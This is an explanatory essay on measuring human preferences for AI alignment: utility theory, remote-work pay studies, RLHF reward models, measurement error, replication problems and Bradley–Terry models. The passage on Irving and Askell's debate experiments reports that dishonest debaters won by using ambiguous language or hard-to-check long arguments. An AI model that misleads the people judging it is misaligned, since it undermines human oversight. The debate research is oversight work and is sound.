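# Measuring Human Preferences for AI Alignment: What Psychology and Surveys Can and Cannot Supply

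## Preferences, utility functions and how alignment uses them

*AI Safety Needs Social Scientists* (2019) defines AI alignment as the task of making artificial intelligence systems reliably do what people want. The essay urged psychologists, economists and political scientists to work on the human side of the problem, which arises because nobody can write down what people want as a list of rules. The essay uses "human values" to mean a person's full set of detailed preferences, which general goals such as happiness or loyalty do not determine. Those preferences depend on many facts about the world and vary between cultures and situations, and people often cannot explain their own intuitions. One approach is therefore to learn values from data by asking people many questions about which actions or outcomes are better, training a model on the answers, and building an AI system that does well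 according to that model.

People can't answer all such questions reliably and accurately, because their knowledge and reasoning are limited, they have biases, and different ways of asking bring out different answers. Alignment therefore involves uncertainty about people's answers as well as about the machine learning. A good part of it is measurement, of a kind that economists and psychologists were attempting long before there were AI systems to align.

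### Preference and utility

A preference, in the sense that matters here, is narrower than a liking. The Stanford Encyclopedia of Philosophy's entry *Preferences* (2006) defines it as a subjective comparative evaluation: a particular person ranks X above Y. Take a software engineer, Ana, with two job offers. One pays $200,000 and requires her to come to the office. The other is the same job done remotely, for $160,000. If Ana ranks the remote job higher, she prefers it, whatever anyone else thinks of the bargain and however little she likes either job. (Whether her ranking exists before somebody asks for it, or Ana makes it up while answering, is a real dispute in psychology.)

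A utility function represents such rankings by assigning higher numbers to the outcomes Ana prefers. If only the order matters, the remote job and the office job could get 2 and 1, or 900 and 3. To make the size of the gaps meaningful, theorists use gambles. Suppose the remote job gets 1, having no job gets 0, and Ana finds the office job as good as a lottery with a 90% chance of the remote job and a 10% chance of no job. Then the office job gets 0.9. With numbers set this way, Ana prefers whichever gamble has the higher expected utility, which is the average of the utilities weighted by their probabilities. The zero point and the unit are still arbitrary, as on a thermometer. John von Neumann and Oskar Morgenstern proved in 1944 that such a function exists for anyone whose preferences obey certain consistency rules, called the choice axioms.

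"Utility" once meant an amount of pleasure, and economists assumed that people preferred whatever gave them more of it. In the early twentieth century, Vilfredo Pareto objected that nobody had an accurate way to measure pleasure. Economists came to treat preferences as basic and utility as a number that represents them, so a person can maximise her utility without being happy.

### Asking people and watching them

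Researchers can learn about Ana's ranking by asking her, which yields a stated preference, or by seeing which job she takes, which yields a revealed preference. Both kinds of data exist for remote work. Cullen, Pakzad-Hurson and Perez-Truglia (2025), in *Home Sweet Home*, collected the job offers of 1,396 American tech workers and recorded which ones they took. Earlier surveys had estimated that a typical worker would accept a pay cut of 5 to 10% to work remotely. Cullen and colleagues estimated a cut of about 25% from the workers' actual job choices.

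Their method shows how a utility function comes out of behaviour. They assumed that each worker picks the option with the highest utility, and that utility has a part the researchers can see and a random part they cannot:

U = 1.239 × ln(pay) + 0.367 (if the job is partly or fully remote) + random term

The two coefficients are those that best fit the recorded choices in the simplest version of the model. Dividing the second by the first gives 0.296, which corresponds to a pay cut of 25.6%. Ana's remote offer involves a cut of only 20%, so the remote job has the higher utility in this model, but only by 0.09. Under the form of randomness the researchers assumed, that gap means about 52 in 100 people with Ana's two offers would choose the remote job.

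Survey data give the opposite ranking. Respondents in IT earning more than $150,000, the group most like Ana, would accept an average pay cut of 15.8% to work remotely. Someone with that preference would want a remote salary of about $168,000 and would turn down $160,000.

Cullen and colleagues think the choices are nearer the truth than the survey answers, because the stakes were real and because they suspect that workers understate their answers in case employers use them to justify lower pay. That is plausible, but the evidence is weaker than the headline numbers suggest. The 95% confidence interval for the 25% estimate is 10.5 to 40.7%, which includes the survey figure. Remote jobs may also differ from office jobs in ways the researchers could not observe, although the estimate held up when they controlled for employer ratings, benefits and location. Where a worker had not yet accepted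 an offer, they counted the one the worker called most likely, so some of the "revealed" preferences were stated. A later version of the study, with more than 3,000 employees, again estimated 25%.

Choices are also imperfect evidence of preferences because they depend partly on beliefs. If Ana takes the remote job because she wrongly expects to keep her current team, her choice reflects that mistake as well as her preferences.

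### Reward functions and reward models

Reinforcement learning trains a system by trial and error. The system acts, receives a number, and adjusts its behavior to collect more in future. The rule that assigns the numbers is called the reward function. It usually scores each action in each situation, and the value of a whole course of action is the sum of the scores. In a video game, the reward can be the points the player earns. Researchers also treat a person as having a reward function and look for the one that best explains what the person does. Ana's, for example, might add a fixed amount for each dollar she earns and subtract a fixed amount for each hour she commutes.

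Since nobody behaves with perfect consistency, that inference needs an allowance for error. Zhi-Xuan, Carroll and colleagues (2024), in *Beyond Preferences in AI Alignment*, describe the most common one, Boltzmann rationality, under which the probability of a choice c is

P(c) ∝ exp(β × expected utility of c)

When β is zero, the person chooses at random, and as β grows, she gets closer to always choosing the option with the highest utility. The job-offer model has the same form, with β set to 1.

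For many tasks, nobody knows how to write a reward function by hand. In the textbook *Reinforcement Learning from Human Feedback*, Lambert prints two short poems about an optimistic goldfish, written by different chatbots, and asks which is better. No formula can answer that, but people can compare the poems, and a developer can train a second model, called a reward model, to predict such comparisons. Another textbook, Stanford's *Machine Learning from Human Preferences* (2025), presents the whole family of methods as using human feedback to guide learning where an engineer would otherwise have to define the goal in advance.

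Reinforcement learning from human feedback (RLHF) combines these ideas. *Alignment as Jurisprudence* (2026) calls it the foundational alignment technique of the current era and reports that all the leading laboratories use it. It has three steps.

1. **People compare outputs.** A language model writes two answers to the same request, and an annotator, a person paid for the work, marks the better one. (Some schemes ask for a rating of a single answer.)
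2. **A model learns to predict the comparisons.** The reward model reads an answer and returns one number, r. In the standard set-up, the predicted probability that people prefer answer A to answer B is 1 / (1 + exp(r(B) − r(A))). Equal scores mean an even split, and a gap of 1.1 means that A wins about 75% of the time. This is the arithmetic of Ana's two offers again, with pieces of text in place of jobs. Training adjusts the scores until the predictions fit the annotators' marks as closely as possible.
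3. **The AI system trains against the reward model.** The language model writes new answers, the reward model scores them, and training makes high-scoring kinds of answer more likely. No person needs to look at these answers. The reward model stands in for the annotators, including on answers unlike any they ever saw.

One variant, direct preference optimisation, trains the language model directly on the preference pairs, without a separate reward model, as *A Six-Dimensional Taxonomy of Post-Training Adaptation Techniques with Applications in AI Governance* (2026) explains. Other developers replace or supplement the annotators with an AI system that judges answers by a set of human-written principles. *AI Alignment Strategies from a Risk Perspective* (2025) describes this method alongside RLHF. For mathematics and code, where a computer can often check the result, developers can reward correctness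 without using anyone's preferences.

In *RLHF May Not Reflect Genuine Preferences*, Ghafouri, Choi and colleagues (2026) write that RLHF assumes that each annotator has a preference about the answers, that the task captures it, and that combining the annotators' judgments recovers the true signal when they disagree. They doubt that the first two assumptions hold for many questions about values, but think them reasonable where one answer is clearly better than the other.

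### Predicting, describing and deciding

A reward model is a tool for predicting what people pick. Three claims about it are easy to confuse, but each needs its own support: that it predicts what people pick, that it shows what people prefer, and that it shows what the system should pursue.

A prediction is judged only by whether it is correct. A job site may accurately predict which of the two offers Ana will click on from the order of the list or the size of the button, even though neither has anything to do with her view of the jobs.

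To describe what Ana prefers, we have to decide what "prefer" means. Zhi-Xuan and colleagues point out that people use it to mean being disposed to choose something, liking it more, or judging it better all things considered. These can differ. In *What Do You Think Would Make You Happier?*, Benjamin, Heffetz and colleagues (2012) asked people about another pair of jobs, one paying $80,000 and allowing 7.5 hours of sleep a night, the other paying $140,000 and allowing 6. They asked which job people would choose and which would make them happier or more satisfied. Among 425 patients in a Denver doctor's waiting room, 87% gave the same answer to both questions. Another 12% said they would choose the higher-paying job even though the one with more sleep would be better for their well-being, and only 1% said the reverse. Random mistakes would have been about equally common in both directions,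 so these people seem to have been answering two different questions. Among Cornell University students, 23% would take the money against their own predicted well-being. All the choices were hypothetical, so people might choose differently if offered real jobs.

Suppose an AI assistant is negotiating for one of those students, and the job she would choose is not the one she expects to be happier in. More data on her choices will not settle which job the assistant should pursue, because that depends on what it ought to do for her. Some philosophers would have it follow her "ideally considered" preferences instead, the ones she would hold after calm and fully informed deliberation. However, the Stanford Encyclopedia of Philosophy notes that there seems to be no easy way to work these out from her actual preferences. Zhi-Xuan and colleagues would have the assistant follow standards that suit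 its role and that the people affected have agreed on.

RLHF uses a single number, the reward, in three ways. Developers fit it to predict annotators' comparisons, tend to read it as a record of what people prefer, and then train the system to pursue it. Fitting the reward is ordinary statistics. Reading it as a preference requires evidence about what the annotators were thinking, and adopting it as a goal requires a decision about values that developers cannot derive from the fit.

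### What a bathroom scale can teach

Random error pushes readings up as often as down. UTA Pressbooks' *Measurement error and reducing measurement bias*, a chapter for social science students, gives the example of someone who steps on a bathroom scale twice and gets readings a tenth of a pound apart, perhaps because one foot was partly off the edge. Averaging a hundred readings reduces the typical error to about a tenth of that of a single reading.

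*Accuracy (i.e., Validity)*, training material from the US Office of Research Integrity, gives the example of a scale that adds ten pounds to every reading. This is systematic error, or bias, and taking more readings will only make the owner more confident of the wrong weight. In surveys, bias comes from leading questions, people's wish to look good, and a habit of agreeing with whatever the interviewer proposes.

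Reliability means that repeated measurements agree, so a scale that always adds ten pounds may be perfectly reliable. Validity means measuring the intended thing. Macmillan's *Measurements, accurate and inaccurate*, from a statistics textbook, distinguishes validity from both reliability and bias: even a poor scale is a valid kind of instrument for weight, but skull volume is not a valid measure of intelligence, though nineteenth-century researchers could measure it consistently. (Other writers, including the Office of Research Integrity, use "validity" for accuracy in general.) Preference data can be reliable but invalid in the same way if an annotator takes "helpful" to mean "informative" when the developer meant something broader. As Ghafouri and colleagues observe, her ratings may be consistent from month to month, and consistency checks will never expose the misunderstanding.

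Researchers can check a scale with a known weight, but they have no such standard for preferences. The best substitute is to measure the same thing in different ways and see whether the results agree, as when researchers compare what smokers report with a chemical test of their saliva. For remote work, the survey gave 15.8% and the job choices gave about 25%, with no standard to show which is more accurate.

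How much this matters depends on what the number is used for. If a company only wants to know whether its staff value remote work at all, the spread doesn't matter, because every estimate from 5 to 25% is above zero. It does matter for setting Ana's salary, since on $200,000 the difference between 5% and 25% is $40,000 a year. Errors are a bigger problem for an AI system that searches a huge range of possible actions for the one with the highest score. If the system overestimates the value of a strange option that no pollster would ask about, that error alone can make the option score highest.

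*AI Safety Needs Social Scientists*, however, counts a system as aligned if it recognises what it does not know and either chooses actions that would be acceptable whatever the answer turns out to be, or waits and asks. Such a system could work with a much rougher estimate of what people want, provided it could tell where the estimate was rough. How precisely human preferences must be measured may therefore depend on how the measurement will be used.

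## Proposals for an empirical science of human values

In *Intelligence Explosion and Machine Ethics*, Muehlhauser and Helm (2012) suggested that scientists might one day extract a person's utility function directly from the brain. They worked at the Machine Intelligence Research Institute, an AI safety nonprofit, and were considering a machine that would pursue its goal with enormous power and no common sense. If told to maximise pleasure, it might fill the universe with tiny digital minds, each repeating one blissful experience forever. None of the moral theories they examined seemed safe to give such a machine, so they turned to psychology and neuroscience to find out what people value and why it is so hard to write down.

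### Swapped photographs

Part of their evidence came from an experiment by Petter Johansson and colleagues (2005). The researchers showed men two photographs of women's faces for a few seconds and asked them to point to the more attractive one. They then laid the photographs face down and usually handed each man the one he had chosen, but sometimes used sleight of hand to give him the other. Either way, they asked him to explain his choice. Very few of the men noticed the switch, and the rest explained a choice they had not made. Men who had picked a solemn-faced woman gave reasons such as "I like her smile." Psychologists call this choice blindness.

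Muehlhauser and Helm conclude that people don't seem to know their own desires. The experiment supports the narrower claim that people can sincerely invent reasons for a choice. Each man pointed at a face before the trick took place, and nothing in the result suggests that he pointed at the wrong one. His preference between two strangers was also very weak, whereas Ana, the software engineer with two job offers, would presumably notice if she were given the job she had rejected. Still, if an annotator marks one answer as better and then explains why, the mark may be better evidence of her preference than the explanation.

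### A utility function hidden in the brain

Economists have generally claimed only that people behave as if they were maximising utility, not that anyone does the calculation. Muehlhauser and Helm write that it was therefore a surprise when neuroscientists found neurons in the primate brain whose firing rates track the expected value of the available actions. This seemed to give researchers something physical to measure. But people's choices are inconsistent, and can change when a researcher merely rewords the options.

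Their explanation begins with the idea that the brain values actions in more than one way. "Model-free" valuation, the basis of habit, favours whatever brought a reward in the past. "Model-based" valuation uses a mental picture of the world to work out where an action will lead, which takes more effort. Muehlhauser and Helm suggested that a person may have a consistent utility function within the model-based system, hidden because habit interferes with her choices.

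Suppose Ana has lunch at a burger place on eight days out of ten and at a noodle bar on the other two. Thomas Nielsen and Finn Jensen had published a method in 2004 for learning a utility function from inconsistent behaviour like this. According to Muehlhauser and Helm, who credit it as the first such method that a computer could run in a reasonable time, it treats inconsistent choices as random deviations from a true utility function. On that reading Ana prefers burgers and slipped twice. On the hidden-function reading, she may go to the burger place out of habit and choose noodles on the two days when she stops to think. Muehlhauser and Helm give no formula, but their idea amounts to something like this:

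strength of an option = w × (model-based value) + (1 − w) × (habit value)

The weight w is high when Ana is deliberating and low when she is on autopilot. Suppose her model-based system values noodles at 1 and burgers at 0, and habit does the reverse. She eats noodles whenever w is above one half. A researcher who knew w for each lunch could work back to her model-based values. If she is usually on autopilot, a researcher who assumed random slips would conclude that she likes burgers, and would grow more certain with every lunch. Random slips average out over many lunches, but habit pushes her choices in the same direction every time, like a bathroom scale that always adds ten pounds.

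The plan was to use neuroscience to predict when and how far habit overrides deliberation, and to correct for it. Even this would be "only a preliminary step". Muehlhauser and Helm wanted an AI system to act on the values people would have if they knew more and had the desires they wished to have, because they thought people's present values were too accidental and contradictory. The extracted utility function would be the starting point for working out those values.

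Muehlhauser and Helm's proposal depends on the model-based system being more consistent than the person, which they present only as a possibility. But they also report that the brain usually encodes value relative to a shifting reference point, such as whether a person feels that she owns the object or where her attention is. If deliberate valuation does this too, the hidden function will be inconsistent as well. Habit is a poor explanation for their main example of inconsistency, the effect of wording, because psychologists have produced that effect with one-off questions about unfamiliar situations, where people have no previously rewarded choice to repeat.

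It is also unclear why the model-based system should be the one that counts. Muehlhauser and Helm call habit "blind" and "stupid" and expect that people would side with deliberation if they understood their own brains. They may be right, but they offer no data for this prediction about people's considered judgments. Brain scans and behaviour cannot settle which of Ana's lunches expresses what she values.

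*NeuroAI for AI Safety* (Mineault, Zanichelli and colleagues, 2024) still includes the idea among the ways neuroscience might make AI safer. It proposes inferring the brain's reward functions by combining behavioural data, neural networks and comparisons between species, but describes many of its proposals as embryonic.

### Looking inside a preference

Sotala (2016), in *Defining Human Values for Value Learners*, argues that utility functions have worse problems than inconsistency. He objects that economists record what a person chooses but not why. This is often enough to predict purchases, but it is less useful when the world changes and people have to decide how their old values apply.

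His example comes from property law. American landowners traditionally controlled everything above their land, "to an indefinite extent, upwards". Under that rule, every airplane flight across the country would have trespassed on countless properties. Congress made the airways public, and in 1946 the Supreme Court upheld the decision. A machine given only the information that landowners wanted control of the sky could not have worked out that this outcome was reasonable. It would also have needed information about why they wanted that control, which would have shown how little they stood to lose.

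Choices can also misrepresent what a person wants even when she understands the options. In one test, a child sees a tray with five treats and another with two, and receives the treats from the tray she does not point to. Three-year-olds often point to the five treats even though they understand the rule. A model built on their choices would rank two treats above five.

Sotala proposed a definition from reinforcement learning, where the "value" of a situation is the reward an agent can expect from then on. A situation can therefore be valuable because of what it leads to, and its value can spread to earlier situations. For example, someone who is afraid of snakes may refuse to go to the zoo, and then start to dread any occasion when a friend might suggest going. Sotala suggested that human values are concepts that group together situations that have brought rewards, and that the brain stores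 their value partly as good or bad feelings attached to the concepts.

An AI system built on this definition would first learn what a person experiences as rewarding, including food, emotions and moral approval. It would then map her concepts and the feelings that go with them, and use the map to rank possible outcomes. It could also estimate how rewarding she would find life in new circumstances. The system would apply the same test to its own conduct, so it could not rewire her brain to make her easier to please if her values condemned doing so.

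Sotala acknowledged that his theory was unfinished and too unspecific to make new predictions. He relied on intuition in giving priority to what people like over what they merely want, as an addict wants a drug. He also noted that the brain may have several reward-learning mechanisms and that his theory did not yet describe how they interact. And he saw no reason to expect a person's values to produce a consistent ranking. People can resolve some conflicts by thinking them over, but settling one dilemma may weaken an intuition that matters to the next, so the order in which Ana considers her dilemmas could change which values she ends up with. In that case she might arrive at any of several utility functions, and neuroscience could not reveal which was hers.

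More recently, de Font-Reaulx (2025) addressed the landowner problem in *Machine Theory of Mind and the Structure of Human Values*. He points out that people care about far more than they can ever show through their actions, so an AI system must predict most of their values from a small sample. He argues that values have a rational structure, which would allow a system to infer some of them from others. For example, if Ana wants to work remotely because she wants time with her children, a system could use that reason to help predict how she would feel about a job with long business trips.

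### Mammalian emotions and the replication problem

A system that learns values from observation has to start with some assumptions. *Mammalian Value Systems* (Sarma and Hay, 2016) proposes taking them from the emotions that people share with other mammals. It divides human values into mammalian values, human cognition, and several thousand years of social and cultural history. For the mammalian part, it uses the seven emotional systems identified by the neuroscientist Jaak Panksepp and the psychotherapist Lucy Biven: seeking, rage, fear, lust, care, panic or grief, and play. Sarma and Hay hoped that a system with a better starting point would need fewer examples and so make fewer dangerous mistakes while it learned.

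One of their examples is a household robot that correctly works out that the family pet is nutritious. Suppose the robot has to learn whether the family's dog is a companion or food, and that each thing it sees the family do with the dog is three times as likely if the dog is a companion. Starting from even odds, the robot needs seven such observations before the odds in favour of "companion" pass 1,000 to 1. If it starts at 99 to 1 in favour, because it already knows that mammals form attachments, it needs only three. If it starts at 99 to 1 against, it needs eleven, and it might cook the dog before it has made them all. Assumptions borrowed from psychology therefore help the robot learn faster only if they are right.

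By 2017, large projects had found that many published results in psychology and other sciences did not hold up when other researchers repeated the work. In response, *AI Safety and Reproducibility* (Sarma, Hay and Safron, 2017) called for a systematic effort to identify the "linchpin" findings about human values, on which much other work depends, and to repeat those first. It also described a dispute that repeating studies might not settle. Panksepp traced emotions to ancient brain systems, while the psychologist Lisa Feldman Barrett argues that people largely construct them through social inference, and that the older research rests on questionable interpretations. If Barrett is right, Panksepp's list of seven systems would be a poor place for a machine to start. *Integrative Biological Simulation, Neuropsychology, and AI Safety* (Sarma, Safron and Hay, 2018) announced an online project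 to collect suggestions for studies to check.

The alignment literature already contained some good candidates. Muehlhauser and Helm had written that moral judgments change significantly when people smell fresh bread, feel clean, or are in a room with fart spray too faint to notice consciously. The support for this was thin from the start, since they cite three studies and the one on pleasant smells, judging by its title, was about task performance and helping, not moral judgments.

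Other researchers have repeatedly tested the cleanliness idea using a closely related 2008 study, in which Simone Schnall, Jennifer Benton and Sophie Harvey reported that people judged moral wrongs less severely after being led to think about cleanliness, or after washing their hands following a disgusting experience. Replication Index's *Dr Schnall's R-Index* (2014) gives the statistics for an experiment with 40 participants. The two groups differed by 0.6 of a standard deviation, but the 95% confidence interval ran from just below zero to 1.47, so the true effect could have been very large or absent. If the true effect was 0.6, an exact repetition with 40 participants had a 46% chance of reaching statistical significance. If it was 0.2, the chance was 9%.

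In *Does Cleanliness Influence Moral Judgments?*, Johnson, Cheung and Donnellan (2014) repeated both experiments with the original materials and many more people (209 in the first). They had a better than 99% chance of detecting effects as large as the original ones, but found no evidence that cleanliness made judgments milder.

In *Clean Data*, Schnall replied that the new participants had given so many of the harshest possible ratings that a difference could hardly show. In *Does cleanliness influence moral judgments?*, Huang (2014) argued that the effect depends on how much effort participants put into their answers. Other attempts have had mixed results. FORRT's *With a Clean Conscience*, an entry in a replication database, lists a failure and a success from 2013, another success from 2014 and an uninformative result from 2018, among others. Schnall's objection may justify calling the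 large replication inconclusive, but it does not strengthen the 40-person experiment. If cleanliness has an effect at all, it is probably much smaller than the first study suggested.

This somewhat weakens the support for Muehlhauser and Helm's view that trivial surroundings sway moral judgment, although the cleanliness replications do not test their claims about smell. It is mildly good news for anyone who wants to measure values, because a judgment is easier to measure if washing one's hands doesn't change it. The idea of a hidden utility function is unaffected because it rests on different evidence. The result most supports Sarma and colleagues' case for replication. Sarma and Hay had themselves cited an experiment by Schnall and others on disgust and moral judgment, which is the kind of finding a replication project should check.

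### People playing the part of machines

*AI Safety Needs Social Scientists*, which Geoffrey Irving and Amanda Askell wrote while at OpenAI, proposes learning about people's values by asking them questions, without having to analyze the brain, and using experiments to find out when the answers can be trusted.

They also had reasons besides bias to doubt direct answers. Judging whether an injury resulted from malpractice may require knowing both medicine and law. Choosing the best transit system for a city takes more calculation than anyone can do in her head. The right answer can also depend on local custom, and then the wording of the question matters. In a game where one player hands money to another and trusts him to return a fair share, asking earlier players how much he *should* return could reveal their community's standard, but asking how much people usually return would not.

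Irving and Askell wanted the answer a person would give with all relevant knowledge, unlimited time and help in avoiding her biases. Philosophers call this reflective equilibrium, and they concede that it may not be well defined for real people. One way to approximate it is debate, in which two AI systems argue for different answers and a person decides which of them gave the most true and useful information. In Irving and Askell's example, a person is choosing between a vacation in Alaska and one in Bali. One debater objects that her passport won't arrive in time for Bali, and the other replies that an expedited passport takes only two weeks. She can weigh these points even though she might not have thought of them herself.

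Whether this works depends heavily on the judge, because a gullible or prejudiced judge would train the debaters to mislead her rather than argue honestly. In 2019 AI systems could not yet hold such debates, so Irving and Askell proposed that people play the debaters as well. The experiments would measure whether telling the truth was the winning strategy for a given question and judge.

They had tried this informally. In one game, two debaters saw a photograph of a cat or a dog, and one of them had to lie about which it was. The judge could not see the photograph, but each debater could reveal a single pixel at the end. The honest player usually won, by forcing the liar to make claims about smaller and smaller parts of the picture. This result may depend on the debaters being human, because people find it hard to invent consistent details quickly and an AI system might not. In a debate between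 computer scientists, a lay judge believed the liar because she had misunderstood the question, and the honest expert never realised that she had.

Experiments like these need questions with known answers, so they measure people's ability to judge arguments and reveal little about their values. A judge who can spot a lie about a dog may be no help in deciding whether Ana should take the remote job. Irving and Askell therefore proposed testing whether skill at judging transfers between subjects. They also suggested a way to get closer to values. In one experiment, economists sent employers around 5,000 résumés and found that otherwise identical applicants got different response rates depending on whether their names sounded white or African American. Nobody knows which applicants deserved a call, but most people agree that the name should not matter. Researchers could therefore test whether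 hearing a debate makes judges less sensitive to the name.

Some of this work went ahead. *Cognitive Science*, a research agenda from the UK government's AI Security Institute, reports that human experiments at OpenAI had exposed flaws in debate by 2020. Dishonest debaters could win by using ambiguous language or by making long arguments whose errors were hard to find. Researchers proposed a form of cross-examination to deal with the ambiguity, but later experiments have not used it, and the institute is asking for further tests.

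### The call for cognitive scientists

Few jobs followed the 2019 essay. In *Social scientists interested in AI safety*, a computational cognitive scientist described looking for openings and estimated that there were between zero and two positions a year. This scientist had run experiments with thousands of people, and so was close to the ideal recruit. One applicant for such a job at DeepMind reported that the early interviews covered neural networks, coding and algorithms, with no questions about research on people.

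More money is now available through the Alignment Project, a funding programme that the UK's AI Security Institute (AISI) launched in July 2025. AISI's *Funding 60 projects to advance AI alignment research* announced the programme's first grants, chosen from more than 800 applications, and put total funding at £27 million, with contributions from OpenAI, Anthropic and Microsoft among others. The programme supports cognitive science along with several other fields, but the three projects that the announcement describes in detail concern the design of safer AI systems, the economics of incentives, and the mathematics of training.

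In its agenda for cognitive scientists, which builds on Irving and Askell, the institute asks for help with human error. One question is whether developers should give more weight to confident annotators. Suppose one annotator accurately reports being right 90% of the time, three others accurately report being right 60% of the time, and all three disagree with her about which of two answers is better. A majority vote would go against her. But if their errors are independent and each answer was equally likely to be the better one beforehand, the odds in her favour are 9 to 1.5 × 1.5 × 1.5, which gives her about a 73% chance of being right. The gain disappears if she is overconfident, so the institute also suggests giving less weight to people who misjudge their own accuracy. No weighting will help if all four share the same bias. Other questions are whether annotators do better when they discuss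 their answers first, take longer, or have help from an AI system.

For these problems, UK AISI assumes that each output has a true quality that people could in theory discover. This assumption is reasonable for computer code, which either works or doesn't. But it leaves open how to measure preferences when there is no correct answer, which was the problem Muehlhauser and Helm hoped to solve.

In *The Cognitive Science of AI Alignment*, a 2026 workshop proposal, Voudouris, Roberts-Gaal and colleagues from the institute and several universities call on cognitive scientists to join AI alignment research. They say that their discipline has so far had a limited role in shaping the most advanced AI systems. They want to know what human feedback measures, given decades of evidence that irrelevant alternatives and arbitrary starting numbers distort people's judgments. They also reject the idea that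 values are a fixed and coherent target. In their view, values are hidden, as Muehlhauser and Helm thought, but also depend on context, differ between people and change over time, perhaps partly through conversations with AI systems.

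## What a utility function requires of the data

Muehlhauser and Helm hoped to find a utility function in the brain, while Voudouris and colleagues doubt that human values are coherent enough for one to exist. The choice axioms in von Neumann and Morgenstern's theorem define exactly how coherent those values would have to be.

### The four axioms

Suppose Ana's employer is considering three contracts for her, all at the same pay. Contract A allows four remote days a week, B allows two and C allows none. Write A ≽ B if Ana finds A at least as good as B, A ≻ B if she strictly prefers it, and A ~ B if she finds them equally good. Write pA + (1−p)C for a lottery that gives her A with probability p and otherwise C. The axioms, which the Stanford Encyclopedia of Philosophy's *Decision Theory* (2015) sets out in similar terms, must hold for every outcome and every lottery:

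- Completeness: A ≽ B or B ≽ A, or both. Ana can compare any two options, even if she only concludes that they are equally good.
- Transitivity: if A ≽ B and B ≽ C, then A ≽ C. Her ranking never runs in a circle.
- Continuity: if A ≽ B ≽ C, then B ~ pA + (1−p)C for some probability p. No outcome is so good or so bad that it outweighs the others at any odds.
- Independence: for any C and any p above zero, A ≽ B exactly when pA + (1−p)C ≽ pB + (1−p)C. If Ana prefers four remote days to two, she also prefers a coin toss between four days and none to a coin toss between two days and none, since tails brings the same result either way.

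The usual defence of transitivity is the "money pump". If Ana preferred A to B, B to C and C to A, then starting with C, she would swap it for B, swap B for A, and pay a little to swap A for C, ending up with the contract she started with and less money. Continuity is more plausible than it first looks. Many people say they would never risk their lives for $10, but the Stanford Encyclopedia of Philosophy points out that the same people would cross a street to pick up a $10 bill. People often violate independence in experiments, though it sounds harmless. Completeness has the weakest philosophical support, since many philosophers see nothing irrational in having no view about how two very different things compare.

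Von Neumann and Morgenstern proved that a person's preferences obey the axioms if and only if some function u gives the higher expected utility to whichever lottery she prefers. They also assumed that she cares only about the final probabilities, not about how many draws it takes to settle the result. The function is unique except for its unit and zero point. If u represents Ana's preferences, so does a × u + b for any positive a and any b, and no other function does.

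### From gambles to numbers

A ranking of outcomes is not enough to guide decisions under risk. The Stanford Encyclopedia of Philosophy's *Normative Theories of Rational Choice* illustrates this with a walker deciding whether to take an umbrella when the chance of rain is 60%. She would most like to be dry with her hands free, then dry with an umbrella, then wet. If these outcomes have utilities of 10, 5 and 0, taking the umbrella has an expected utility of 5 and leaving it has an expected utility of 4. If the utilities are 8, 4 and 2, the expected utilities are 4 for taking it and 4.4 for leaving it. The ranking is the same in both cases, but she should take the umbrella in the first and leave it in the second.

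As with Ana's job offers, a researcher can find the right numbers with gambles. Set u(A) = 1 and u(C) = 0, and suppose Ana becomes indifferent between B and a lottery for A or C when the chance of A reaches 70%:

u(B) = 0.7 × 1 + 0.3 × 0 = 0.7

The first two remote days are therefore worth more than twice as much to her as the next two, 0.7 against 0.3. The ratio between these gaps stays the same whatever unit and zero point the researcher chooses, and a scale with that property is called an interval scale. Ratios of the utilities themselves are meaningless because they change with the zero point. A's utility is 1.43 times B's on this scale, but if A got 5 and C got 1, B would get 3.8 and the ratio would fall to 1.32.

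Extra questions can show whether any utility function fits a person's answers. Let D be a contract with one remote day, and suppose Ana finds it as good as a 40% chance of A (otherwise C), so that u(D) = 0.4. Since u(B) = 0.7 and 0.57 × 0.7 is about 0.4, she should also find D as good as a 57% chance of B (otherwise C). If she says 80% instead, no utility function fits all three of her answers.

Suppose the researcher repeats the first question on several days, and Ana's indifference point moves between 60% and 80%. The first two remote days could then be worth anywhere from 1.5 to 4 times as much as the next two. If her employer offers a choice between B and a 75% chance of A, she should take the gamble if u(B) is 0.7 and choose B if it is 0.8, so an assistant acting for her cannot tell which she would want. It could still safely accept any chance of A above 80% and turn down any chance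 below 60%.

The uncertainty grows when one measurement builds on another. If the researcher measures D using B as the prize, and that indifference point also moves between 60% and 80%, u(D) could be anything from 0.36 to 0.64. The problem is worse for extreme outcomes. Suppose E is a year off at full pay, and Ana finds A as good as a gamble with a 10% chance of E and a 90% chance of C. By the rule in the philosophy textbook *Belief, Desire, and Rational Choice*, u(E) is 1 divided by the chance of E, or 10. If she answers 5% the following week, u(E) becomes 20. The same five-percentage-point change would move u(B) by only 0.05. Measuring the utility of a catastrophe or a utopia this way would require people to be extremely precise about tiny probabilities.

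The theorem does not help with moving answers, because it describes a fixed set of preferences and contains no term for error.

### Adding noise

In 1927, the psychologist Louis Thurstone proposed a model that allows for such movement. Each time Ana compares two options, a random error changes how good each one seems to her, and she picks A if

u(A) + error(A) > u(B) + error(B)

Her chance of picking A therefore depends on the gap between the two utilities and on how the errors are distributed. Thurstone used the bell-shaped normal distribution. If the errors are independent and follow a slightly lopsided curve called the Gumbel distribution, the difference between them follows the logistic distribution, and the result is the Bradley–Terry model:

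P(A chosen over B) = 1 / (1 + exp(−(u(A) − u(B))))

Ralph Bradley and Milton Terry published their model in 1952, but *The many routes to the ubiquitous Bradley–Terry model* (2023) traces it to Ernst Zermelo, who used it in the late 1920s to rate chess players. Reward models use the same formula. Fang, Han and colleagues (2026) note another way to derive it in *Recent advances in the Bradley–Terry model*: among all models that give each option the same average score, this one leaves the outcomes as random as possible. That makes it a natural default, but it isn't evidence that people's errors fit the model.

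If Ana picks A over B 75% of the time, the odds are 3 to 1, and the utility gap in the Bradley–Terry model is the natural logarithm of 3, about 1.1. In Thurstone's model, which assumes normal errors (scaled here so that their difference has a standard deviation of 1), the gap is 0.67. Most of that discrepancy is a change of unit, like the one between inches and centimetres, but the models also differ on the relative sizes of gaps. If Ana picks the year off over B 99% of the time, its lead over B is 4.2 times A's lead in the Bradley–Terry model and 3.4 times in Thurstone's. At 99.9%, the figures are 6.3 and 4.6. The two models nearly agree about close contests and disagree most about lopsided ones, where a researcher would need thousands of repetitions to measure the choice rate.

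The size of the errors matters as well as their shape. If Ana is tired and her errors double in size, a utility gap of 1.1 leads her to choose the better option only 63% of the time. A researcher who did not know she was tired would conclude that the gap had halved.

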